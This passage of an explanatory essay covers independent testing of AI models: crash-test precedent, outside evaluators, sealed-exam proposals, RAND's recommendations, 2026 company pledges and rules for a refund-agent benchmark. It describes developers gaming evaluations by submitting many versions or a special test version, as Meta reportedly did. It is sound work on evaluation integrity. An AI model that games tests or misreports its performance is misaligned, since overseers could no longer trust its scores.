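Car safety offers a precedent for outside testing. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and publishes the ratings. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it a few months later. Most manufacturers now advertise good results. A crash-tested car is the same as those on sale, but a developer can change an AI model overnight, so AI evaluators have to repeat their tests after release.

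Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and ARC Prize already test AI models independently. They run the models themselves, usually around or after release, but they don't share a protocol. Agreeing on one would be difficult, though the others could follow ARC Prize and publish scores from both a standard harness and one that uses the developer's own features. NIST's guidance could become a shared starting point, but it is still a voluntary draft.

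Wohnig and colleagues would go further and treat evaluations like supervised exams. Models would run in a sealed environment under identical conditions, and a network of outside reviewers would write the questions and check the records. This would remove most of the choices developers can now make. Companies with closed models would have to hand over their software or let the examiners run it remotely, but if it ran remotely, the examiners couldn't easily confirm which version had answered.

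In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments and charities pay for ongoing evaluation outside the leading AI companies, with hidden tests under strict access controls. They name METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND itself among the organisations that already do some of this work. RAND could therefore gain from its own report's advice, though that doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

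In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that third-party evaluators would work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes external auditors but has no legal force.

Unlike people who run outside leaderboards, embedded evaluators could see results that a company would rather not publish. Their value will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish without the company's permission. Auditors who check internal controls may never look at the benchmark table in a launch announcement. As of December 2026, it was too early to tell whether either promise would change how companies report their scores.

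### Rules for the refund benchmark

The shop doesn't have to refuse the $6,000. It could accept up to a third of the money from any one supplier, with payment due before testing starts and no refund for a bad score. Like every other supplier, D's could suggest types of request that are difficult for agents, but it would see only the 20 public practice requests. The shop would name its funders next to the scores.

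The shop would also need a rule about private tests. If a supplier submitted 27 versions of agent D, each with a true success rate of 80%, luck alone would give the best one a score of about 88%. The shop could limit each supplier to three versions, which lowers the expected best score to about 83%. If it then retests the winning version on 100 fresh requests and publishes only the second score, that score will average 80%, however many versions the supplier tried.

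The attempts in one fresh run cost $60, and the shop also has to prepare the new requests. For that run, it should buy access to the agent through an ordinary customer account, because a supplier could submit a special version for testing, as Meta did. If the agent on sale scores much lower than the submitted version, the shop should publish both results.
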